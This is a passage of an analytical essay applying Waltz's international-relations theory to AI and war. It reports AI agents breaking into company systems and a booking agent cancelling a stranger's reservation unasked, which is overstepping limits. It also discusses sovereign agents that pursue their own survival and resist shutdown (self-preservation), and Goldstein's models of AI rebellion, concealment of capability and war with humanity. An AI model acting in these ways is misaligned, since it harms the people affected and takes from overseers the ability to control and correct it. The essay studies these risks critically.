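Lindsay argues more broadly that institutions determine what military automation can do. Drawing on economics, he divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. He uses "judgement" to mean deciding which outcomes are worth having. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. As AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable because they complement it.

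Stable institutions give commercial AI the data and clear goals it needs. A ride-hailing company can automate its route-finding because it has standard maps, records of earlier trips and an agreed aim. War offers little of this, because wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies deceive, and factions within a government disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in the parts of war that most resemble peace, such as logistics and personnel administration. An army that wants to automate more will need additional rules, standards and staff to maintain the data and settle disputes about goals. Its enemy will try to corrupt that data or shift the fighting to situations the systems weren't trained for.

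He finds a precedent in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make its software reliable. Programmers normally repair military software in the field, and in Vietnam some left debugging notes on the walls of trucks. But a missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for repairs, and nobody could test the system realistically in advance.

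Lindsay's argument is now a poor guide to what machines cannot do. In 2023 he described the AI of the day as automated prediction and left judgement to humans. Newer agents, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI explains, can handle more complex objectives over much longer periods, so they make many of the smaller judgements along the way. An army may now be able to automate tasks that he thought unsuitable. But more capable agents do not resolve disagreements between a foreign ministry and a general staff over what a war is for, or create records of wars that never happened. His argument therefore still explains why two armies might use the same model very differently.

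### Whether AI agents go rogue

If AI is only part of an organisation, then people or their organisations should be answerable for whatever it does. Deven Desai, a scholar of technology law, argues in *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that "AI agents don't go rogue" and that only humans do. He was responding to a series of hacks in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face and into government sites, Anthropic's Claude into the systems of four companies, and Google's Gemini into three companies during security experiments. Desai objects that headlines about rogue machines make the hacks seem beyond the control of the companies that built the AI. He names the problem after the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a computer nearly starts a nuclear war. Software with a fixed objective will try every available means of reaching it, so people who set no limits should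 not be surprised by the result. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

One of the Anthropic incidents supports him. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes how Anthropic told agents in a cybersecurity test that they were inside a simulation, but had mistakenly given them access to real systems. People made the mistake, and a more careful organisation would have avoided it.

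Another of CSIRO's examples is harder for Desai. A user asked an agent to handle gym bookings and to move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the booking software did not enforce its own restrictions and cancelled somebody else's reservation, which the user had not told it to do. Desai could answer that somebody should have forbidden this, but CSIRO points out that nobody can foresee every route a capable agent might find, and that even a clear rule works only if the agent understands when it applies. SIPRI adds that an agent does not always respond to the same instruction in the same way. The user had decided to delegate, the developer to release the agent, and the gym to buy weak software, but no person had decided to cancel the booking.

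Desai's argument is stronger as a claim about responsibility than as a claim about causes. A company that releases an agent without limits should answer for the damage, although Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the law still has essential gaps, especially for model developers. But saying that people set up the system does not explain why one model cancels the booking and another, given the same instruction, requests confirmation first. Where models differ in this way, part of the explanation belongs to the first image.

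Delegation could create the same gap in a war. If Deeks's underwater vehicles started one, an inquiry might find officials who had approved the design, the patrol and the rules of engagement, but nobody who had chosen to fight. The state could still be the actor, because by Waltz's test the decision would count as its own if the government that had delegated the power to fire then stood by the shot. If the government disowned the shot and apologised, the rival would have to decide whether to believe it.

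### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The relation between a state, a firm and an AI model became a legal question in 2026. Anthropic had made Claude available to American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024, but its contracts prohibited using the model for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered that his department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared that Claude posed a significant risk to the department's supply chain, and officials then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

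The government had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts that reviewed them reached opposite results. In August, a federal court in California set aside one as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the administrative record behind the government's actions "slim". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that the continued use of Claude presented a security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk.

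The September ruling is still the latest. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

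The judges in the majority sometimes spoke as if the danger lay in the model. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that it was "still unpredictable", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. By Waltz's argument from constancy, these traits cannot fully explain why the department excluded Anthropic. Every large language model is hard to predict and inspect, yet the department had launched its own AI platform with Google's Gemini only months earlier. Anthropic differed from Google in refusing to change its terms.

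The firm is therefore a better candidate than the model. It had a policy, defended it at considerable cost and acted as one body throughout. It could influence military operations through its contract and through training, since Claude's constitution ranks Anthropic above its customers. The department could escape the contract by changing supplier, but the influence of training is harder to escape. Even if the department had its own copy of Claude that Anthropic could not alter, the values the company had given the model might still lead it to decline an officer's task, in line with the firm's policy.

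The actors in this dispute were the state and the firm. Claude made no demands and took no part in the negotiations, but it was the subject of the dispute and a means by which one side could influence the other. This supports the second-image view, though the organisation whose internal make-up matters may be a supplier as well as a state.

The case also involves a domestic restraint on war, Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous warfare, which was unusual because it came from a private company rather than from voters or a legislature. Thayer (2026), who supported the government in the case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an army cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The objection is serious and would apply equally to a company that wanted its models used more aggressively than the government did.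 But if the designation stands, other suppliers will have seen the possible consequences of refusing, and limits on military AI will depend more on what the law forbids.

The state could overrule the firm here because it had other suppliers and thought it could remove Claude within 180 days. It might not always have such alternatives, and an army that could not replace its supplier would have to bargain with it. Miah Hammond-Errey, whom Erskine and Miller also introduce, argues that a few American technology companies increasingly control AI infrastructure and could undermine the autonomy of states that rely on AI when deciding whether to use force.

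## AI as an independent power comparable to a state or firm

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had money, managers and a policy of its own. Its AI model, Claude, had none of these. But an AI system that owned assets and made demands on its own behalf would be in something like Anthropic's position, or even a state's. In Waltz's vocabulary, it would be a unit of the international system, and states might have to deter it, bargain with it or fight it.

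Classifying an AI as a unit identifies what kind of actor it is but doesn't explain why it would go to war. It might attack because of a goal it acquired in training, which is a first-image explanation, or because nobody could guarantee its safety, which is a third-image explanation. The philosopher Simon Goldstein develops the third-image explanation in detail in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025).

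### What a unit needs

The states in Waltz's theory have goals, control resources, can act as a single unit, and have no superior that can compel them. An AI would have to meet the same four conditions to count as a comparable power.

Current AI agents have goals in the sense that they steer towards an outcome, but a state's goals do not end when it finishes a job. This difference is central to *Sovereign Agents*, a 2026 report by Ben Hayum and two colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to *Guilty On Two Counts*, an AI-written blog post about the report (Hermes, 2026), *Sovereign Agents* calls an agent "persistent" if it runs outside human control but pursues a fixed goal that it could complete, and "sovereign" if it pursues its own survival indefinitely. The agents behind the 2026 hacks described at the start of CNAS's summary were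 persistent at most, because they had narrow aims that they could complete.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face also had no resources of their own. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay about ownerless AI, points out that they kept running on OpenAI's computers. They did not copy themselves elsewhere or try to obtain other computers, so somebody could have shut them down as a last resort. An independent agent would have to cover its own costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Dawn Song and her co-authors, describes an agent as self-funded once its revenue covers its computing, storage and other running costs. Such an agent could keep running after its operator lost interest or disappeared.

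Small-scale examples of financially independent AI already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which language-model agents hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to pay for their upkeep and create successor agents. Some of them survived in the market and others died out. But having a wallet does not make an agent powerful. Hyperdimensional predicts that competition will push the pay for ordinary online work down to subsistence level, and an agent that earns just enough to keep running is closer to a street trader than to a government that can tax millions of people.

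A single AI agent can clearly act as a unified actor, but it is much less certain whether thousands of copies, or many different models, could do so together. Most of the power that an AI might have depends on whether they could.

The absence of a superior is the hardest condition to judge. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) defines "agentic sovereignty" as an agent's capacity to persist, act and control resources when the infrastructure it runs on prevents anyone from overriding it. This differs from a state's sovereignty, because an agent that nobody can override may still be under a government's authority. No government has authority over France, but a government still claims authority over a fugitive who has evaded the police for years, and it can seize his house. One way to draw the line is to ask what it would take to compel the agent. If a court order to a bank or a cloud-computing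 company would stop it, the agent is subject to a government. If stopping it would take a campaign with heavy losses on both sides, the agent and states are in a condition of anarchy, regardless of its legal status.

No known AI system comes close to that. The CNAS definitions also suggest that an agent could become independent of its owner without becoming a power. In Hermes's summary, an agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep itself hosted and revise its own directives. A state would have little reason to bargain with such an agent. Expanded sovereignty adds five capabilities, including acquiring resources, coordinating with other agents and resisting shutdown.

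### The comparison with a firm

A firm has goals and resources and can act as a unit, but it is subject to a government. In 2022, for example, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a grieving customer that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and, as *Principals* (D’Souza, 2026) recounts, argued in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay. The customer could rely on the chatbot's promise because the airline had the money to honour it and the tribunal had the power to make it do so.

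An AI with its own money could in principle take the airline's place. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of the economy in which agents transact at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. Hyperdimensional proposes a system of permanent identities for agents that have no owner. Under this system, lawful agents could trade, while governments and firms could shut criminal ones out of the legitimate economy and freeze their assets.

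Under such a system, a serious conflict of interest would probably lead to a lawsuit or a police operation. Unlike two states, two firms that distrust each other can still sign a ten-year contract, because a court will enforce it even if one of them becomes much richer in the meantime. An AI in the position of a firm could therefore accept a promise about its future treatment, and humans could accept its promises, without either side trusting the other. The third image would not apply to their relations because they would not be in anarchy.

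The arrangement works only while the government is stronger than the AI and is not the other party to the dispute. If the dispute were about whether the government may switch the AI off, the government's courts would be judging the government's own case. Enforcement may also have gaps. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. But the platforms are companies, and national governments could still step in.

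Firms have sometimes come close to being states. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India, though the British Parliament could regulate it and in 1858 transferred its territories to the Crown. In a November 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie imagined alliances of AI companies that would take over some traditional functions of states and build digital rather than territorial empires. If that happened, the companies would be the new units of the international system, and their AI systems might not be independent of them.

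### Goldstein's structural approach

Goldstein starts from the fact that most conflicts of interest do not end in war. War destroys things that both sides want, so conflicting goals alone cannot explain it. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can anticipate an opponent's actions, and have roughly as much power as humans. He expects the goals to conflict partly because nobody has solved the technical problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, and partly because almost any goal is easier to pursue with more resources and autonomy, which humans will be reluctant to give up.

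He explicitly places his analysis at the structural level, looking at relative power and the incentives facing each party. He sets aside the aims of particular leaders (the first image) and the competition among interest groups within a state (the second), because we can say little about the leaders and factions of the future. He also assumes that both sides will mostly act rationally. He calls this a "worst-case scenario", which is an odd name because passion and error would only add to the causes of war. His conclusion is stronger if war is likely even without them.

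The explanations he then gives are less purely structural than this suggests. Several depend on traits of AI systems that two human states in the same position would not have, such as opaque reasoning and the capacity for sudden improvement. Anarchy matters because no third party can check what each side says about its strength or hold either side to a bargain.

### From scattered agents to a government

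A war needs organised sides, and AI systems have no government. Goldstein answers that they might form one in stages. They could begin with labour strikes against companies that employ them, then pool money for research that would benefit them all, and adopt voting rules for joint decisions. Later they could set up police to protect themselves from attack, and finally collect taxes backed by the threat of force. A very large corporation run by AI for the benefit of AI might reach the same position without going through these stages.

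AI systems could also fight without a state of their own, as rebels do. Most wars today are civil wars. Goldstein thinks AI systems that had few or no rights in human states would have a powerful incentive to rebel. States with weak institutions would be the most vulnerable, and a successful rebellion in one of them could produce the first AI state.

Goldstein gives little reason to think these paths likely, though they are conceivable. Governments usually suppress private police forces and rival tax collectors long before those groups can resist an army, and an AI police force would also depend on a supply of electricity. He argues that it matters little whether the opponent is one superintelligent agent, a swarm of copies or a union of different systems, because the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players. That is reasonable once somebody commands the AIs' combined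 strength. Until then, "AI" is not a single player, and humanity is not one either, because it consists of rival states.

### The bargaining range

Goldstein takes his model of war from the political scientist James Fearon. Two parties, A and B, are dividing resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources and the winner takes the rest. A wins with probability *p*, so A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war and will reject any smaller share. B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so it will let A have at most 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The bargaining range is the set of shares for A between these two limits.

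If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources by fighting. A will accept 0.4 or more, and B will let it have up to 0.6, so both prefer any division in between to war. If A currently has only 0.3, it would rather fight than leave things as they are, but B can prevent the war by giving up a little more than 0.1.

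Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is what B can expect from war rather than the most that A can get. In this example, his formula would shrink the range to a single point at 0.4. The slip does not affect his conclusion. The correct range is always as wide as the share that war would destroy, so a peaceful bargain exists whenever war would destroy part of what is at stake and both sides agree on the odds.

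The model therefore has to explain why parties sometimes fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both. They may disagree about who would win, which is an information failure. They may also both prefer some deal to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it, which is a commitment problem.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, while humanity puts the AI's chance at 40 per cent. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI will demand at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of them. Humanity expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from war, so it will concede at most 0.52, and no division satisfies both. With this much destruction, bargaining fails whenever the AI rates its chance of winning more than 25 percentage points higher than humanity does. If war would destroy half the resources, some division would satisfy both sides however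 much their estimates differed.

Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds would be hard to estimate. Scores on AI tests do not translate into chances of victory. There has never been a war between humans and AI, and the fighting might be over data and networks, where there is little experience. Biological weapons might be useless against machines. AI systems also reason in ways their makers cannot fully interpret, behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations and decide much faster than people.

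He recognises that both sides could be equally unsure and still settle on similar odds. But he expects their estimates to diverge because they may analyse evidence differently and each has a reason to exaggerate its own strength. He also thinks people will be overconfident. Many doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents, and someone who regards them as docile tools will see no need to bargain with them.

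The last point may be weakening. After the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026, The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reported an intense debate about AI escaping human control. Developers can also run an AI model thousands of times under controlled conditions before it becomes anybody's opponent, which they can't do with a foreign army. This helps less if the model behaves differently during tests or keeps improving after it escapes, but it means that how much people know about AI capabilities depends partly on how much effort they put into measuring them.

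### Power shifts

Even perfect information would not prevent a war that arises from a commitment problem. One such problem is a power shift, which leads Waltz's state A to attack its neighbour today because it fears what the neighbour could do in ten years. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason. Goldstein thinks humanity would often be in state A's position because AI systems keep getting more capable.

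A two-round calculation shows how this could lead to war. Suppose the AI and humanity divide resources worth 1 in each round and value both rounds equally. A war in the first round would decide who gets the resources in both, but its lasting damage would reduce their value to 0.8 per round, so the victor would get 1.6 in total. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now, humanity can expect 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 from fighting at once.

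If humanity waits, it can get at most everything in the first round, which is worth 1. By the second round, the AI's chance of winning a war has changed to *p*₂. If the AI makes the last offer, it will offer humanity only what humanity could expect from fighting, 0.8(1 − *p*₂). Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.8(1 − *p*₂), which is less than the 1.12 humanity could expect from attacking if *p*₂ is above 0.85. If humanity expects the AI's chance to reach 0.9, it will attack, because waiting would bring it at most 1.08.

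Both sides would be better off with a deal than with war. Suppose the AI gave up everything in the first round and promised humanity 0.2 in the second. Humanity would get 1.2 and the AI 0.8, compared with 1.12 and 0.48 from war. But when the second round came, the AI could offer 0.08 instead, and humanity could do no better by fighting. Humanity can foresee this, so it has no reason to rely on the promise unless somebody can enforce it.

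The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the AI's chance of winning were only 0.1 now, humanity would expect 1.44 from fighting and would attack if it thought the AI's chance would rise above 0.45. A weak AI that will grow is therefore in more danger than a strong one, and it has a reason to hide its prospects. But if humanity made the last offer, it could keep 0.2 in the second round even if it were certain to lose a war. Together with everything from the first round, it would get 1.2, so at the original odds it would have no reason to attack. Keeping some bargaining power may matter as much to humanity as limiting what AI can do.

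Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power. Researchers have found that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems that help to design better AI systems could speed up progress. Sudden jumps worry him most because the rising side can make concessions along the way when power shifts gradually, but a large jump may require more compensation than that side can offer. However, his own warning about AI tests applies here too, because if test scores do not translate into chances of victory, steady improvements in those scores do not either.

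Some bargains shift power between the parties. The Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, give whoever holds them a military advantage, so any division of them affects the next dispute. Goldstein thinks the main disputes with AI might be of this kind. An AI that humans allowed to improve itself would be stronger in every later bargain, and one that accepted an off-switch would be weaker.

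One important difference from rising states is that people build AI systems and supply their chips and electricity, whereas Sparta did not build Athens. While an AI is weak, a preventive "war" against it may amount to closing an account or turning off a server, with almost no losses. The preventive-war model applies only once people can no longer do this. Humanity could avoid the dangerous shift in power by not creating it, but rival firms and states would all have to hold back.

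### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's remaining commitment problem concerns how far a war would go. He models it as a stag hunt, the game that Waltz took from Rousseau. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint too.

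The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often coordinate through focal points, conspicuous stopping places that each expects the other to recognise. A coastline is one, and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons is another. Most of these limits depend on symmetry, as when each side spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own.

An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory to protect. Any of its systems might take part in the fighting, and its data centres might be in human cities, so attacking them would kill people. Biological weapons would threaten only humans. Goldstein concludes that a war between humans and AI could escalate towards total war even if both sides wanted to limit it.

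He may overstate the asymmetry. Data centres and power stations are large, expensive and easy to locate, so an AI that depended on them would have something to lose. An AI spread across dozens of cloud providers, as Hyperdimensional imagines, would offer fewer such targets. In any case, a lack of focal points mainly explains why a war would escalate, not why it would start. It might even make both sides more reluctant to start one, because an unlimited war destroys more and so widens the bargaining range.

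### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about the odds, Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily relevant capabilities, research into how models reason, and wargames. To prevent power shifts, he would limit the growth of AI capabilities and rule out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. To create focal points, he suggests separating civilian from military AI and perhaps giving AI systems physical bodies. He also adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish "price lists" for acts of war, perhaps by matching each human city with a particular computing cluster. More radically, humans could give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica.

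Other proposals aim to make peace more valuable or rebellion harder. AI systems with property and contract rights could trade with humans and would lose that trade in a war. If AI systems differed greatly from one another, or identified strongly with the states they operated in, they might find it hard to organise against humanity.

Some of these remedies work against each other. Designing every AI to think like a human would make estimates of the odds more alike, but it would also reduce the differences that might keep AIs from uniting. An AI with a strong national identity would be less likely to join a rebellion, but it could fight more willingly in its country's wars against other humans. Granting AI systems territory carries the greatest risk. It would give both sides a border to respect, but it would also give the AIs a base and help create the independent power that Goldstein fears.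 Property rights look safer because a government can grant them while it can still enforce them against either side, which is the advantage of treating AI like a firm.

### A democratic AI state

Goldstein's last proposal draws on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never go to war with each other. He suggests that humans might make war less likely by including AI systems in existing democracies or by building a new, democratic AI state. This is a second-image remedy in a paper meant to analyse war structurally. It resembles the liberal hopes that Waltz criticised, although it depends only on his concession that some forms of state may be more peaceful than others.

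All the evidence for the democratic peace comes from human democracies, and the explanations for it may not apply to democracies with AI citizens. Kant's explanation is that citizens hesitate to approve a war whose burdens they would bear, but an AI citizen with a backup copy might risk very little. Elections also depend on nobody being able to manufacture voters, and an AI could copy itself before a vote. If each copy had a vote, AIs could soon become the majority. If copies shared one vote, somebody would have to decide which systems counted as the same citizen.

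Even a well-designed AI democracy would gain only part of the peace that democracy can bring, because democracies rarely fight each other but often fight other kinds of state. It might live peacefully with Canada and still go to war with a dictatorship. Elections would not stop its power from growing either. A human democracy that expected to be helpless against it in ten years would have to believe that the AI democracy's voters would still be friendly then. Shared institutions might make that easier to believe, particularly if humans and AI systems had governed together for some time, but nobody has experience of such a government.

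### AI far stronger than humanity

All of this assumes that the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Goldstein concedes that the model does not apply to a much stronger AI, just as it does not apply to people who step on anthills. He focuses on what he calls a wide middle range of capabilities, where AI systems are strong enough to be dangerous but not so strong that they have no need to bargain.

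The formula still produces a bargaining range outside that middle range, but a deal within it could leave humanity with very little. Suppose that an AI is 99 per cent certain to win and that the war would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources. The AI would demand at least 98 per cent, and humanity would do better to concede up to 99 per cent than to fight. Peace would then leave humanity with between 1 and 2 per cent, and an AI that could win without any resources being destroyed would have no reason to leave it even that much.

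How long the model applies therefore depends on how wide the middle range is and how quickly AI passes through it. If AI systems remained comparable to states for decades, there would be time to negotiate, build institutions and learn from minor crises. If they went from easy to switch off to impossible to resist within a few months, there might be no period in which bargaining mattered. The two-round calculation makes a rapid leap more worrying, because expecting one gives humanity a reason to attack first. After the leap, what humanity kept would depend on the AI's goals, and the explanation of humanity's fate would return to the first image.

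## AI as a feature of the international system

AI could make war more likely by changing the situation states face, even if it does no fighting, advises no one and pursues no goal. Suppose it made submarines much easier to find. A state that relies on hidden submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack would have to fear losing them if it waited during a crisis, and it might fire first. Its missiles might be decades old, and there might be no faulty machine, reckless leader or aggressive government to blame.

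Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the usual way of sorting AI risks misses cases like this. Analysts tended to divide the risks into misuse, in which somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, in which an AI system does something nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective to examine how a technology changes the environment and incentives of decision-makers.

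Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system of 1914 as a historical example. Because train timetables interlocked, armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to start and widen a war that many governments entered for defensive reasons. Historians still disagree about how much the railways contributed, as they acknowledge, but the example shows how a technology could help cause a war even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

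### The one-agent test

A risk is structural if it would have stayed about the same had one agent behaved differently. Punishing a user or training an engineer better will do little to reduce such a risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. Stopping one person from crossing a steep slope does little to prevent an avalanche if hundreds of others cross it.

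AI can add to the pressures that push states toward conflict. Besides exposing submarines, it might help hackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis. Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

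The Uber case shows that the test's answer depends on which outcome one asks about. A stubborn manager could have kept automatic braking enabled and saved that pedestrian, but she would have done much less to reduce the chance of a similar crash somewhere in an industry where every firm felt the same pressure. This difference matches Waltz's distinction between immediate and permissive causes.

A government can relieve the pressure on all its firms at once by requiring every car to have a working brake, but no authority can do the same for states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. An adversary could sincerely say the same about the United States. Both would be like Rousseau's hunters, each watching the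 others for the first sign that they will leave.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a blog post that draws on this work, recommends treating structure as a perspective on risk rather than a type of risk. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and partly a product of incentives, so it makes little sense to ask what share of all AI risk is "structural". One can still ask how much a particular risk would fall if the incentives changed.

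### AI systems among the agents

The agents in the 2019 article are people, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, and AI is part of their surroundings. Google DeepMind's later definition, which Dafoe helped to write, adds AI systems to the agents. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among "people, organizations, or AI systems". A harm counts as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.)

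AI can enter a structural explanation of war in two ways. It can be part of the conditions states face, as when AI exposes their submarines. It can also act within those conditions, as when two states' automated defences escalate because each reacts to the other's moves. Both explanations belong to Waltz's third image because they place the cause of conflict in the situation, but only the first treats AI as a feature of the international system.

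Research on groups of AI systems gives some support to the wider definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that systems adapting to one another can produce dangerous feedback loops, and notes that most work on AI safety still examines one system at a time. According to *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), agents that are each well aligned can still take part in harmful collective behaviour. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described interactions among AI systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate danger, which is close to what Waltz meant by a permissive cause.

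The word "structural" can also excuse people too easily. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, said in a 2023 discussion that it suggests no particular person or organisation was at fault. He was replying to the AI researcher David Krueger, who had objected to calling AI disasters "accidents". Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, accepted that there was a rhetorical argument against the structural label but thought it often described reality better. He worried that people would simply expect developers to be more careful and would overlook their incentives to be less careful. But people who act under such incentives are still responsible for what they do, as Uber's engineers were when they switched off the brake under pressure.

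Shah and colleagues at DeepMind excluded structural risks from their safety plan. They explain that such risks often need separate solutions and new norms or institutions, which a single developer can hardly provide.

### Waltz's narrower idea of structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" to mean almost anything in the environment that affects people's incentives, whereas Waltz meant only how the units stand in relation to one another. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he distinguished changes *of* the system from changes *in* it. He placed big changes in transport, communication and warfare at the level of the units, even though they strongly affect how states interact. He called nuclear weapons the greatest such change in modern history, and perhaps in all history, but they still left anarchy in place.

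By this standard, neither the railways of 1914 nor AI that finds submarines is part of the structure. Such technologies would give states new abilities and new fears without changing which states, if any, have authority over others.

Ruggie (1983), in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, explains that Waltz criticised most systems theories for treating the system as the sum of its units' attributes and interactions. A system defined that way is only a result of what the units do, so it cannot help explain their behaviour. Waltz thought the organisation of authority did explain it. He therefore defined structure narrowly and excluded even economic exchange. If he had included every important technology, the term "structure" would have covered circumstances in general.

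Several scholars have nonetheless tried to place technology outside the units. The political scientist Glenn Snyder proposed a category of "structural modifiers", which includes institutions, norms and military technology. These modifiers affect states generally and change how strongly the structure acts on them, but are not part of the structure. Anarchy always gives states some reason to fear their neighbours, and they have more reason when the available weapons reward whoever strikes first.

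In *The Logic of Anarchy*, Buzan, Jones and Little (1993) proposed the related idea of interaction capacity, which is how easily the units of a system can move goods, people, information and armed force among themselves. It depends on shared technology and organisation. Ancient Rome and Han China had no common superior, but neither could march an army to the other, so the anarchy between them had almost no consequences. AI agents that let rivals exchange cyberattacks within seconds would make anarchy more consequential, since each state could do more to the others in less time.

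Even some theorists who build on Waltz's work give technology a large role. Offense-defense theory studies what happens when attacking becomes easier or harder than defending, and Lynn-Jones, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, classifies it as a variation of structural realism, the school that Waltz founded. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's worry that AI will favour hackers over defenders is an offense-defense argument.

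### The strain from nuclear weapons

An article on the international relations website E-IR argues that nuclear weapons had already exposed a flaw in Waltz's theory. Waltz came to believe that they made war between their owners extremely unlikely, however many great powers there were. He used them to explain why the great powers stayed at peace when the Soviet Union collapsed and the number of great powers fell from two to one. His theory was supposed to explain peace among great powers by structure, but this explanation relied mostly on a unit-level technology. The article asks why democracy or trade could not also outweigh structure if nuclear weapons could.

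The article goes further and argues that nuclear weapons undercut all three parts of Waltz's structure. They reduce the risk of attack that makes anarchy dangerous. They set nuclear states apart from others, because such states do not wage major war on each other. They also make comparisons of military strength less important, since a few surviving warheads are enough to deter. Waltz replied that peace comes from deterrence, which still belongs to the structure because it is a relation between states that depends on how nuclear weapons are distributed.

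The first part of this criticism is stronger than the second. Waltz's structure explains less about war and peace in a nuclear world. But the international system is still anarchic even if anarchy has become less dangerous, and nuclear states still tax, legislate and defend themselves like other states. His reply also has the awkward consequence that if the distribution of one weapon can count as structural, the distribution of advanced AI might too.

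Snyder's category seems the best place for AI that has spread among many states. It treats the danger as one that all states share rather than as an attribute of each one, and it does not require the claim that a technology rearranges authority. Waltz's narrower definition is still useful for asking whether AI could change the structure itself, which even nuclear weapons did not do.

### A lead in AI and the nuclear balance

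Of the three parts of structure, AI could most easily change the distribution of capabilities. One state might use it to become far richer or better armed than the rest. Many people in Washington fear that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate the world. James Fearon, whose bargaining model Goldstein borrowed, thinks this unlikely. His essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He uses "AGI" broadly, for everything from current models to superintelligence.

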